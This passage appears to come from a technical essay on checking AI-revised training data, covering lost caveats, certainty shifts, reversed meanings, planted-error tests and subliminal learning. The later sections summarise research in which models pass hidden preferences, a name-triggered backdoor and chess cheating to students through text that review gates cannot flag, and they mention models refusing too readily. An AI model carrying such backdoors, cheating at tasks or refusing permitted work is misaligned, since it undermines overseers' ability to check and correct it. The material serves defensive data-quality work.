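The strictness of the review could explain much of that difference. Given the same evidence, the same model upheld 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The survey's verifiers also upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 32.2% of suspected wrong doses. A reviser may therefore still lose content often, even if the reviewer seldom rejects a revision for that reason.

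### The procedure on a short answer

Suppose a user asks what helps a child's cough at night. The original answer (invented) is:

> A teaspoon of honey before bed can ease a night-time cough. Honey is never safe for a baby under 12 months, because it can cause infant botulism. A child whose cough lasts more than three weeks should see a doctor, and a child who is struggling to breathe needs emergency help.

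The reviser has instructions to make it warmer:

> Poor thing! A teaspoon of honey at bedtime can soothe a night-time cough. If it's still there after three weeks, see your doctor, and get emergency help if your child is struggling to breathe.

The revision reads well and still contains two pieces of safety advice, so a reviewer looking for faults in it may find none. In the first call of the list-then-check procedure, the model receives only the original and the consistency criterion. It writes one item per line and grades each. In a second call, the model receives the items without their grades, so that the grades don't affect how thoroughly it searches, and gives a quotation for each item it marks "present".

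| Item from the original | Grade | Verdict on the revision |
|---|---|---|
| A teaspoon of honey before bed can ease the cough | Supporting | Present: "A teaspoon of honey at bedtime" |
| Babies under 12 months must not have honey | Critical | Absent |
| Honey can cause infant botulism | Supporting | Absent |
| See a doctor if the cough lasts over three weeks | Critical | Present: "after three weeks, see your doctor" |
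| Get emergency help if the child struggles to breathe | Critical | Present: "get emergency help" |

Ordinary code then confirms that the quotations appear in the revision, but rejects the revision because a critical item is missing. The reviser can be told which item to restore.

Each exception should be listed on its own line. If the first call had written "honey eases coughs in children over 12 months" as one item, the second might have matched honey, coughs and a child in the revision and passed the item even though the age limit was missing. A hedge, however, should stay on the same line as the claim it qualifies.

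When a revision is meant to remove something, the first call can mark each item "keep", "remove" or "optional". In the earlier answer about mould, the instruction to add vinegar would be marked "remove", and the gate would reject any revision that still contained it.

### Which losses matter in alignment data

None of these studies tested reviewers on revised training answers, so applying their results here is an inference. Checking a revision should be easier in some respects, because the original is usually much shorter than a consultation and there is less reason to leave things out of a revision than out of a clinical note. The gap in detection between additions and omissions still seems likely to persist, since it appeared in poems, answer keys and clinical notes, but the detection rates shouldn't be applied to revisions.

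The most obvious danger is losing caveats, such as the one about babies. Losing a condition can be just as serious. For example, shortening "you can record the call if everyone on it agrees" to "you can record the call" turns a limited permission into a general one.

A reviewer can easily miss that a revision has dropped the reason for a refusal. Suppose the original response declines to help a user read a partner's messages because that would invade the partner's privacy, and offers to help the user raise their worries with the partner instead. A revision that says only "Sorry, I can't help with that" still refuses, so a reviewer might call it consistent with the original. But a model trained on many such revisions has less information about why this request differs from a request to recover one's own messages, and might start refusing both.

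The grades need a written rubric. An item could count as critical if losing it would change what a reader does, expose someone to harm, or remove the reason the answer helps or refuses. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade details without a rubric, agreement between them (kappa) was 0.18. With a rubric it was 0.66, although some of the models and items differed.

### Planting omissions to test a reviewer

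Naturally occurring omissions are slow to collect because bad revisions are rare. It's much quicker to take revisions that people have confirmed as good and remove something from each.

The tester chooses one item from the original, such as the honey warning, deletes it everywhere it appears in the revision, and repairs only the grammar. The tester also keeps the intact revision as a control. Removing one item at a time makes the test suitably hard and shows which loss the reviewer missed.

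The deletion needs checking too. In the clinical study, 55 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact failed, most often because the fact remained in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. A person, or a model other than the reviewer, should confirm that only the intended item was removed. The checker should see only the revision before and after the deletion. When Fox and colleagues also supplied the transcript, their checking model wrongly reported that the fact was still present, because the transcript contained it.

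The set of planted omissions should include caveats, conditions and reasons for refusals, along with some cases where a fragment or restatement of the missing content survives. Planting some additions as well would show how much the reviewer's catch rate differs between additions and omissions. The flawed and intact versions should then go separately through the real gate, with the production prompt, to measure the catch rate for planted omissions and the false-rejection rate, respectively. If the gate catches 60 of 100 planted omissions, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 50% to 69%.

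Anyone who adjusts the prompt after seeing the results needs new examples for the final test, and all versions of one original should be in either the tuning set or the test set, not both. In one of the clinical study's prompt searches, the chosen prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to choose it but lost 2.3 points on 47 new ones.

Omissions planted as a test may be easier to catch than those the reviser makes itself. Deleting text can leave an abrupt transition, whereas a reviser that drops a warning also writes the surrounding text so that it reads smoothly. The developer should therefore add every reviser-made omission that people find to the test set, and report the catch rate for those separately.

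## Changes of certainty, direction and detail

A revision can mention everything in the original and still change the meaning. The revised salt answer in the first section kept the claim about blood pressure but changed "may lower" to "will lower". A reviewer checking a list of facts could easily mark that claim "present", since the treatment, the effect and the figure are still there. The same could happen if a revision swapped two figures or changed "at least" to "at most".

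### How often rewriting changes certainty

Certainty distortion is a change in how confidently a text states a claim when the task was only to change the wording. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in five models, which rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. In one case, a model changed a report's statement that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size" to "The heart is a normal size."

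The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty differed from the source, as judged by another model.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
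| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Across the two scientific tasks, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two models did each about equally often. On radiology, the ratio was between 1.5 and 3 for every model except Llama, which lowered certainty more often. Tentative scientific findings were affected most, and every model except GPT-5.4 nano made them sound more certain in 50% to 75% of cases.

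The news task accounts for much of this imbalance. Averaged over the five models, 26.7% of plain paraphrases of scientific findings sounded more certain than the source and about 24% sounded less certain. A developer who looks only for exaggeration would miss nearly half of the changes in certainty. Lost certainty can also do harm, for example if "never mix bleach and vinegar" becomes "it's best not to mix bleach and vinegar".

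At these rates, a gate that treats every change of certainty as a fault could fail roughly half of all paraphrases, whereas the earlier examples assumed that 3% of revisions were bad. When the models rewrote or summarised whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, although Belem and colleagues have not yet validated that version of their measure against people. Longer answers give the reviser more chances to go wrong. If an answer makes five claims and each independently has a 15% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%.

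A workable criterion probably has to tolerate slight changes in most places, but it can still forbid clear changes and be strict about warnings and medical claims.

### Instructions, model size and repeated rewriting

Telling the reviser to preserve certainty helps only partly. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific tasks: preserve the meaning, don't invent anything and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these reduced the share of outputs with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. With the certainty instruction, increases and decreases in certainty were roughly balanced. A dataset revised this way might therefore sound about as confident as its source on average, even if two in five answers had become more or less certain.

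Using a larger model as the reviser doesn't reliably reduce changes of certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of radiology sentences when paraphrasing them, only slightly fewer than the much smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini changed 11.1%. Lowering the temperature to zero increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by adding certainty, so the advice to run a reviewer near zero doesn't apply to the reviser.

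Some pipelines revise each answer several times, as Constitutional AI did. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times to see whether the shifts build up. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the source kept growing, while the share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat. For Claude Haiku, the share that sounded more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

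A reviewer that compares each draft only with the one before it might accept five small changes that add up to a large one. It should compare the final draft with the original.

### Asking a judge about certainty

This study used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, with a set-up worth copying. The model received the two sentences as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which was the original. After reasoning about the signs of certainty in each, it rated which was more confident on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two ratings favoured different sentences, the pair counted as a tie.

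A language model is more likely to notice a change when it sees both texts side by side. When Belem and colleagues asked the smaller GPT-5.4 nano to rate each text alone on a scale from 0 to 1, it often gave both the same score. An older classifier trained to rate certainty gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it.

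To test the judge against people, the group had 129 annotators compare 20 pairs each, from a pool of 240. The annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of about 0.25. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator's correlation with the other annotators.

A reviewer asked specifically about certainty can therefore match a single person, at least on sentences like these. Matching one person is a modest standard when people agree so little, and a correlation doesn't measure how many bad revisions the reviewer would catch. The study also did not test a general question such as "do these texts mean the same?", so the result doesn't extend to one.

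An experiment with planted changes comes closer to measuring how often the judge catches a change. Two stronger models edited scientific findings, usually by only a few words, to make them more certain, less certain or to leave their certainty unchanged. With an earlier version of the prompt, the judge recognised 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. Many of the edits were blunt, such as adding "definitely", so a reviser's own changes are probably harder to catch. Of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, the judge reported a difference in 13 and gave contradictory answers for another 25 when the order of the pair was reversed.

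Those 13 false alarms affect how to read the table of results. GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% on simplified radiology sentences could consist entirely of false alarms. For the scientific paraphrases, suppose the judge catches 95% of real changes and reports a change in 13% of unchanged pairs. If it reports changes in a share r of all pairs, then

true rate = (r − 0.13) / (0.95 − 0.13).

This correction lowers the range from 37.5–64% to about 30–62%. It is rough, because the prompt later changed and the researchers often disagreed about which pairs were equally certain. But false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the result.

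The simplest rule for a gate would be to reject a revision only if the judge answers "clearly" in both orders. The judge gave contradictory verdicts on 7% to 13% of the scientific paraphrases, and a stronger model could not settle many of them. Having a person review every such case would be expensive, and many of the differences are too slight to justify it.

### Reversals that a strict judge accepted

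A revision can also keep nearly all of the original's words but reverse how they relate. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found several such errors while studying whether a model's traits pass into training data through its paraphrases. They had GPT-4.1 nano reword everyday statements and sentences hostile to dolphins or eagles. In some runs, they told the model to love the animal in question.

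GPT-4o mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the group kept only those above 0.95. GPT-5 mini then rescored about 4,000 paraphrases from each of eight runs, including the ones that had failed.

| Sentences | Accepted by GPT-4o mini | Accepted, but GPT-5 mini would reject | Rejected, but GPT-5 mini would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday statements | 84–87% | 1.8–2.0% of those accepted | 8–9% of those rejected |
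| Hostile to dolphins | 54–59% | 1.9–2.1% | 36–39% |
| Hostile to eagles | 39–42% | 1.1–1.5% | 51–52% |

In the strictest run, which used a threshold of 0.95, GPT-4o mini accepted 389 of every 1,000 paraphrases and rejected 611. GPT-5 mini would have rejected only about 6 of the 389 but accepted about 320 of the 611. If GPT-5 mini was right, the run discarded nearly as many good paraphrases as it kept.

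The two judges had different prompts, however. GPT-4o mini was told to assess style as well as fidelity, to penalise awkward phrasing and to choose the lower score when in doubt, so a low score from it could mean that a paraphrase was clumsy but accurate. GPT-5 mini's prompt for the hostile sentences concentrated on reversed or softened opinions.

The errors that GPT-4o mini accepted are more revealing than the percentages. Here are four of them, partly in summary:

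| Original | Paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems would gain more from "reallocating dolphin budgets" | They could gain from "redirecting funds towards dolphins" | Which way the money moves |
| Eagles rob productive species and do little work themselves | Eagles steal from productive species, "which do very little of the work themselves" | Who is idle |
| Something "makes dolphins sicken me" | Something "causes dolphins to become ill" | Who feels sick |
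| Larger formats give visual messages more impact at a distance | Larger formats can "influence visual messages" from farther away | What affects what |

Each paraphrase covers the right topic and most of the right ideas, so a judge that mainly looks for matching content will find little wrong. The first also involves an ambiguous phrase, "reallocating dolphin budgets", which doesn't specify where the money goes. A reader has to infer from the complaint that it should go elsewhere, but the paraphrasing model chose the opposite destination.

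GPT-5 mini caught these errors, but it also rejected some paraphrases that look harmless. One turned a bridge of "eight hundred meters" into a structure of "800 meters". The share of paraphrases it rejected is therefore not an exact measure of the error rate.

This share leaves out every error that both judges accepted, so it doesn't limit how many bad paraphrases could have entered the training data, although Gisler and colleagues argue that it does. If GPT-5 mini caught only half of the remaining errors, and everything it rejected was really bad, a rejection rate of 2% would mean an error rate of 4%. The group read the paraphrases that GPT-5 mini had flagged, but no human checked whether the others were faithful. Both judges also came from OpenAI, so they may well have made some of the same errors.

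A reviewer could check direction by answering a short question, such as "where does the money go?", about each text separately. Code or another model call could then compare the answers. A reviewer that sees only the revision should be less likely to read the original's meaning into it. Certainty, unlike the destination of a budget, is a matter of degree, so checking it requires comparing the texts side by side. None of the studies here tested this approach.

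### Planted errors in numbers and negations

The best breakdown of errors of detail comes from an older benchmark. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in model-written answers and had people confirm them. In the setup closest to a revision check, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, was given the intact answer as a reference and scored the altered one out of 10.

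The group counted an error as missed only if the altered answer got a perfect score. The last column below shows what would happen if a gate also accepted a score of 9.

| Planted change | Scored 10 | Scored 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact reversed | 0% | 12% |
| Number changed | 8% | 36% |
| Unit changed | 13% | 26% |
| Fact removed | 52% | 78% |

Requiring a perfect score would have caught nearly all the reversed facts and most of the wrong numbers, but it would also have rejected 37% of the answers with harmless changes. Accepting a 9 would have let many more wrong numbers through, which is a good reason to avoid a single overall score. Removed facts were the hardest to catch at either threshold, which is consistent with the research on omissions.

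Having the original made a large difference. Without a reference, GPT-4 Turbo failed to lower its score for 59% of the wrong numbers and 46% of the reversed facts. The two tests count misses differently, so their results can't be compared exactly, but clearly a developer should show the reviewer both texts.

*PARAPHRASUS*, a second benchmark from the same year, shows how much the wording of a general question matters. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) asked the small model Llama 3 8B whether pairs of sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content".

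| Wording | Non-paraphrases accepted | True paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "Paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| "Semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| "Expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% |

With the stricter wordings, the model mostly made fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other. Some mistakes occurred with all three wordings. The model accepted a pair in which one sentence said that the coming threat was not from sleeper cells and the other said sleeper cells were the only significant threat. It rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl".

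These models are more than two years old, and current reviewers probably make fewer such mistakes. The 2026 test with planted changes of certainty suggests that a newer model given a narrow question can catch most of the blunt ones. But a judge with a very high threshold passed the errors in the dolphin and eagle sentences, which are equally recent. Doddapaneni and colleagues had no category for quantifiers, words such as "most" and "only" that set how widely a claim applies, so a developer who cares about errors in those will need to plant some.

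### What a comparison of numerals catches

The simple program suggested earlier can report any number that appears in only one of the two texts. Suppose an original answer (invented) says:

> Keep the fridge at 4 °C or below and the freezer at −18 °C, and eat cooked rice within 24 hours.

The program would treat five possible revisions as follows.

| Change in the revision | Is the advice still the same? | Does the program object? |
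|---|---|---|
| "within 48 hours" | No | Yes |
| "within a day" | Yes | Yes |
| "within about 24 hours" | Not quite | No |
| The fridge at "4 °C or above" | No | No |
| The fridge at −18 °C and the freezer at 4 °C | No | No |

The program catches the changed figure, wrongly flags a good revision and misses the other three changes. A list of equivalents, such as "a day" for "24 hours", would remove many of the false alarms. Keeping the unit with each number would let the program catch a change from 5 mg to 5 g.

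The program must also handle differences in typography. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had to standardise dashes, quotation marks and subscripts before comparing scientific abstracts with their rewrites, and this altered 46% of the rewrites. In the human-written abstracts, carbon dioxide could appear as "CO(2)", which a poorly written program might read as containing the number 2. A reviser may also replace the minus sign in −18 °C with a hyphen or a dash. If the program strips out all such marks, it can't tell −18 °C from 18 °C.

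A check that compares only numerals misses added hedges. In one cautious rewrite produced by Wu and colleagues, "46.6% of participants" became "approximately 46.6%", and "about" and "roughly" were added to two other figures, but every numeral stayed the same. When the evidence refuted a claim, cautious rewording made the 11 models they tested 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to accept it.

A language model can catch much of what the program misses by listing each number with what it measures and whether it is exact, approximate, a minimum or a maximum. In the fridge example, the entry for the original text would be "fridge temperature, at most 4 °C". If the model makes a separate list for each text, ordinary code can compare the lists, although it must allow for different names for the same thing.

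Checking against a word list is less reliable than checking numerals. A program can detect that "not", "only" or "may" has disappeared, but the change may be correct, as when "not safe" becomes "unsafe". A claim can also gain certainty without losing a hedge, as when "found" becomes "proved". It's better to treat a missing word as a reason to look more closely than as a reason to reject the revision.

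### Matching the question to the error

The table gives a targeted question or test for each kind of change. Its examples are invented, apart from the one about dolphins. The entries on detection are judgements based on the evidence above, almost none of which comes from revised training answers. Each extra question adds false rejections, so a developer should plant a few dozen examples of each error that matters and keep only the questions that increase the number caught.

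| Error type | Example | Likely detection | Targeted question or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "may lower" becomes "will lower" | Unknown with a general question; about as good as one person with a targeted one | Which text states this claim more confidently? Ask in both orders |
| Direction or roles | Money moves to dolphins, not away from them | A strict fidelity score can miss it | Who does what to whom? Answer for each text separately |
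| Changed number or unit | "24 hours" becomes "48 hours"; "5 mg" becomes "5 g" | A program catches nearly all; a model may miss some | Compare all numbers, with their units, in both texts |
| Swapped numbers | The fridge gets the freezer's temperature | A numeral comparison misses it | What does each number measure? |
| Limit or approximation | "at most 4 °C" becomes "about 4 °C" | A numeral comparison misses it | Is each number exact, approximate, a minimum or a maximum? |
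| Quantifier | "most adults" becomes "adults" | Little direct evidence | Which cases does the claim cover, and how many of them? |
| Negation | "do not refrigerate" becomes "refrigerate" | Usually caught if the reviewer sees the original | What does each text deny or forbid? |
| Comparison | "A is safer than B" becomes "B is safer than A" | Matching words can hide it | Which of the two is safer, according to each text? |

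## What comparing the two texts cannot reveal

To answer the questions in the table above, a reviewer compares each revised answer with its original. Even if the reviewer answers every question correctly for every pair, a model trained on the accepted data could still pick up a preference that appears in none of the answers.

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Subliminal Learning*. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any references to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, even after the group removed numbers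 with negative associations.

### Faithful paraphrases that pass on a preference

Number sequences are a long way from revised answers. The paraphrase experiment by Gisler and colleagues, whose fidelity filter let through the reversals described in the previous section, comes much closer. It had five steps:

1. A system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before any request) told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and think about it all the time.
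2. The model paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, 15 or 16 times each, under strict instructions to preserve the intent.
3. Filters removed unfaithful paraphrases, comments on the task and any paraphrase with a telltale word. For dolphins, these words included "ocean", "swim" and "dive".
4. The group fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.
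5. They asked the new model 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

Fine-tuning on any paraphrases might change a model's answers about animals, so the group trained a control on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote with no system prompt, using the same sentences and fidelity filter. The table shows how many percentage points more often the students of the animal-loving models named the animal than the control did.

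| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

The significance tests measure variation between questions, not between training runs, so the small effects for elephants and wolves might not survive a repeat.

One of the hostile sentences called dolphins "vicious bullies". A model that loved dolphins paraphrased these insults, and a student trained on its paraphrases named dolphins about 52% of the time. The control, trained on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults, did so 34.4% of the time, close to the 31.8% rate before fine-tuning. Frequent mentions of dolphins therefore can't explain the increase. If asked what this dataset would teach, a reviewer would probably have predicted the opposite.

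Some of the signal could still lie in small differences of meaning that the filters missed. Among the paraphrases that the second judge flagged, the group found seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins. These made up 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, which the group considered too few to matter. The group also compared word counts and found "countless" 24 times in the eagle-loving model's paraphrases and once in the neutral model's. The word doesn't obviously suggest eagles, and each original sentence had about ten paraphrases, so the difference could come from the model repeatedly using the word when paraphrasing just two or three sentences.

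### One direction in the model's activations

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed a mechanism. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, a steering vector, can change the model's behaviour. The group calculated two such vectors, or directions, by averaging over many prompts:

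teacher's direction = average of (activations with the "love tigers" prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

student's direction = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before it)

The two directions were closely aligned. On this account, the prompt about tigers shifts the teacher's activations whatever the teacher is writing about. The shift slightly changes the teacher's choice of words in ways that are specific to that model and mean nothing to a reader. A copy of the model can imitate those choices by learning the same shift, which also makes the copy favour tigers.

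The group tested this on paraphrases, using Llama-3.1-8B as both teacher and student. The teacher reworded a standard set of instructions and answers.

| | Teacher's direction | Student's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is it sufficient? | Drop the tiger prompt, add the direction while the teacher paraphrases, and train a student on the result | Add the direction to the model without fine-tuning it |
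| Is it necessary? | Keep the tiger prompt, but remove the direction while the teacher paraphrases | Remove the direction from the fine-tuned student |

Adding either direction produced a preference for tigers, and removing either one suppressed it. Calling the directions "necessary" is a little strong, however, because undoing the student's shift in the main experiment with numbers removed only a little over half of the preference. The group also used different layers and strengths for different tests, which gave each test a better chance of succeeding.

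The theory's predictions have had mixed success. Blank and colleagues found four animals, including rabbits and frogs, for which steering had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the four preferences passed to a student. But Feng, Springer and colleagues later got preferences for rabbits and frogs to transfer strongly in the same model by changing the training settings (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

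### Skills, triggers and cheating

The paraphrase experiments involve only animal preferences, which matter little in themselves. More recent work has found that other traits can transfer too, though not through paraphrases. The case nearest to revised answers is in *Beyond Owls* (2026), where Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a model to count letters, had it answer ordinary instructions, and removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. Training only the attention layers of both teacher and student raised the student's score to 59.8%. The best single steering vector reached 48.8%, so one direction may not account for every trait.

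The group also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number sequences, students answered in French 23.5% of the time when the name was female, and never when it was male or absent. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess task. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before fine-tuning.

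The chess students and the main backdoor students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than the text. Developers who fine-tune on revised answers normally use only the text. The backdoor also transferred through text alone, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to models that process images, where its strength varied with the model and the preference.

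Training settings can determine whether a trait transfers. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, and 87% of the time after training with the most restricted form of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect as adding new examples. A developer with a very large set of revised answers therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning prevents transfer.

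### When the reviser and the trained model differ

In both paraphrase experiments, the teacher and the student were copies of the same model. Evidence on transfer between different models is mixed, but when the student learns from text, the effect is usually much weaker. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models. Even within the Qwen family, a 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the preference for cats by 65.7 points in a copy of itself and by no more than 0.7 points in models of other sizes. In Dubiński and colleagues' work, a letter-counting skill didn't transfer to a model from another family.

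Other teams have found some transfer between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Qwen models trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used many small models to test what the teacher and student need to share for a preference to transfer. When the student was a copy of the teacher's base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control. When the two models had different starting weights and were given their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did. The median increase among those students was 0.8 points, though one gained 61, while the median for copies was 35.3. The strongest transfer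 between different models often occurred after the student had been trained long enough to damage its general grasp of language.

Preferences pass between model families more easily when the training text is ordinary prose, but such text often contains clues to the preference. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, written by a model told to favour Catholicism. A filter had removed answers that mentioned the subject, but about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the group used a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to filter a new version, students named Catholicism about half as often in one set-up. A better reviewer can therefore remove some of the signal if it lies in the meaning of the text.

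### Why a gate can't see the pattern

Suppose an original answer says that eating less salt "may lower" blood pressure. "Might lower" and "could lower" are just as good, so the reviewer should accept any of the three. If the reviser nearly always chooses "might", each revision is still acceptable, but fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce how often each wording appears across the data. The gate cannot detect this pattern because it judges one pair at a time.

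Some of these patterns are easy to find by looking across the dataset. The previous section suggested tolerating slight changes of certainty in most places, but if nearly all of them go the same way, the trained model may become more confident or more hesitant overall. A developer can count these changes among the accepted revisions, along with habits such as opening compliments and offers of further help. Counting is much less useful for something like the love of dolphins, because nobody knows which words to count.

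The gate might also pass on a preference through the texts it chooses to keep. Feng and colleagues studied a method that plants a preference without writing any new text. It starts with existing pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps those in which an instruction to love owls most increases the model's relative preference for the better answer. Student models trained on the selected pairs came to favour owls. A reviewer's yes-or-no verdict selects data much less precisely, so any such effect is probably smaller, but none of these studies measured it.

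### Checks on the reviser and the trained model

Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generates the data and recording where each item came from. In their experiment, asking the reviser its favourite animal would probably have exposed the problem. A developer should test the reviser with the system prompt and settings used in production, and ask about tendencies that matter, such as flattering users, refusing too readily or cheating on tasks.

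These tests can miss a tendency. The teachers in the backdoor experiment answered in French only when a female name appeared, so a test without one would have found nothing. A tendency's measured strength also doesn't fully predict how much of it will transfer. In an experiment where students learned from the teachers' probabilities, Tang and colleagues gave the teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that included statements of that preference. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the start left the teachers' preference about as strong but substantially reduced how much of it their students acquired.

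For each accepted answer, the developer should store the reviser's exact version, its system prompt and instruction, and whether the gate restored the original. These records make it possible to repair the dataset if a reviser later proves to have a fault, though they can't detect the fault by themselves. They also show how much of the data came from a model with the same base as the one in training, where transfer is strongest. Using a reviser from another family should lower the risk. Mixing revisers might help too, since Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect. But each additional reviser will make its own kinds of error, so the developer would have to measure the reviewer's catch rate for each one.

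A neutral reviser provides a more direct test. The developer has the same model revise the same originals with a plain system prompt, passes both sets of revisions through the same gate, and trains a student on each. More revisions may pass the gate from one reviser than from the other, so the two datasets should be the same size and draw equally on the same originals. Training several students on each set is also worthwhile, because a single pair could easily give a misleading result. In Blank and colleagues' experiment with cats, the 95% interval for the average preference across six runs was 49% to 86%.

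This comparison can reveal only what the system prompt added. If the tendency is in the reviser's weights, the plain version will have it too. In that case, an earlier version of the model could serve as the control, as the unmodified model did for letter counting, but the two models may also differ in harmless ways.

The last check is to test the trained model against its earlier version and the control. The developer should include open-ended requests unrelated to the suspected trait, because direct questions can miss it. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories or everyday advice.

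A trial run with a very restricted LoRA might take little compute and be sensitive to simple preferences, which transferred most strongly in that setting. It could miss more complicated traits, so the final model still needs its own test. When Feng and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment, the backdoor transferred best with slightly less restricted LoRAs.

The model's activations may also help, if the developer has access to them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that simple tools can often identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning data from how the activations changed. Revised answers usually cover many subjects, so they may leave fainter traces than narrow data does.

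Blank and colleagues' calculation suggests a more specific test when the reviser and the trained model share a base model. The developer can compute the direction that the reviser's system prompt produces and measure whether fine-tuning moved the new model along it. The developer doesn't have to guess which trait to look for, but the test would again miss anything that comes from the reviser's weights.

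## Human spot checks compared with a model reviewer

People who compare revised answers with the originals are no better able than a model to notice a hidden preference, but they can find bad revisions that a model reviewer has accepted. A spot check covers only a sample of the data, so it helps the developer estimate how many errors remain but removes few of them. To remove the rest by hand, people would have to read all the data, as one recent project seems to have done.

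### Legal cases that people read in full

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models still find a charge proven when the facts no longer support it. Each item in its dataset pairs the facts of a real Chinese criminal case with a version in which one decisive condition has changed. For example, the defendant may have acted in self-defence or been too young to be criminally responsible. Everything else should stay the same, as it should in a safety revision.

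One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cleaned up the original facts, planned the change, wrote the altered version and reviewed it. A rejected version went back with the reviewer's comments for up to two more attempts. If a defence such as self-defence still didn't work, the model tried to change an element of the offence instead, with the same number of attempts. A difficult case could go through six drafts, and the reviewer could miss a fault in any of them.

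The review prompt has eleven points, and the model marks each one as a pass or a fail:

- Five concern the facts. The altered version must preserve the other important facts, avoid contradicting itself, and respect explicit details such as ages and sums of money. The new facts must suit the case without becoming a new story, and they must come before or during the crime, not after it.
- Four concern the law. The altered version must use the legal route it was assigned, include enough facts to satisfy that route, cover every act that would establish the charge, and avoid bringing in a second defence.
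- Two concern giveaways. The text must not state the verdict, and the new facts must read as part of the story, not as a stock phrase added at the end.

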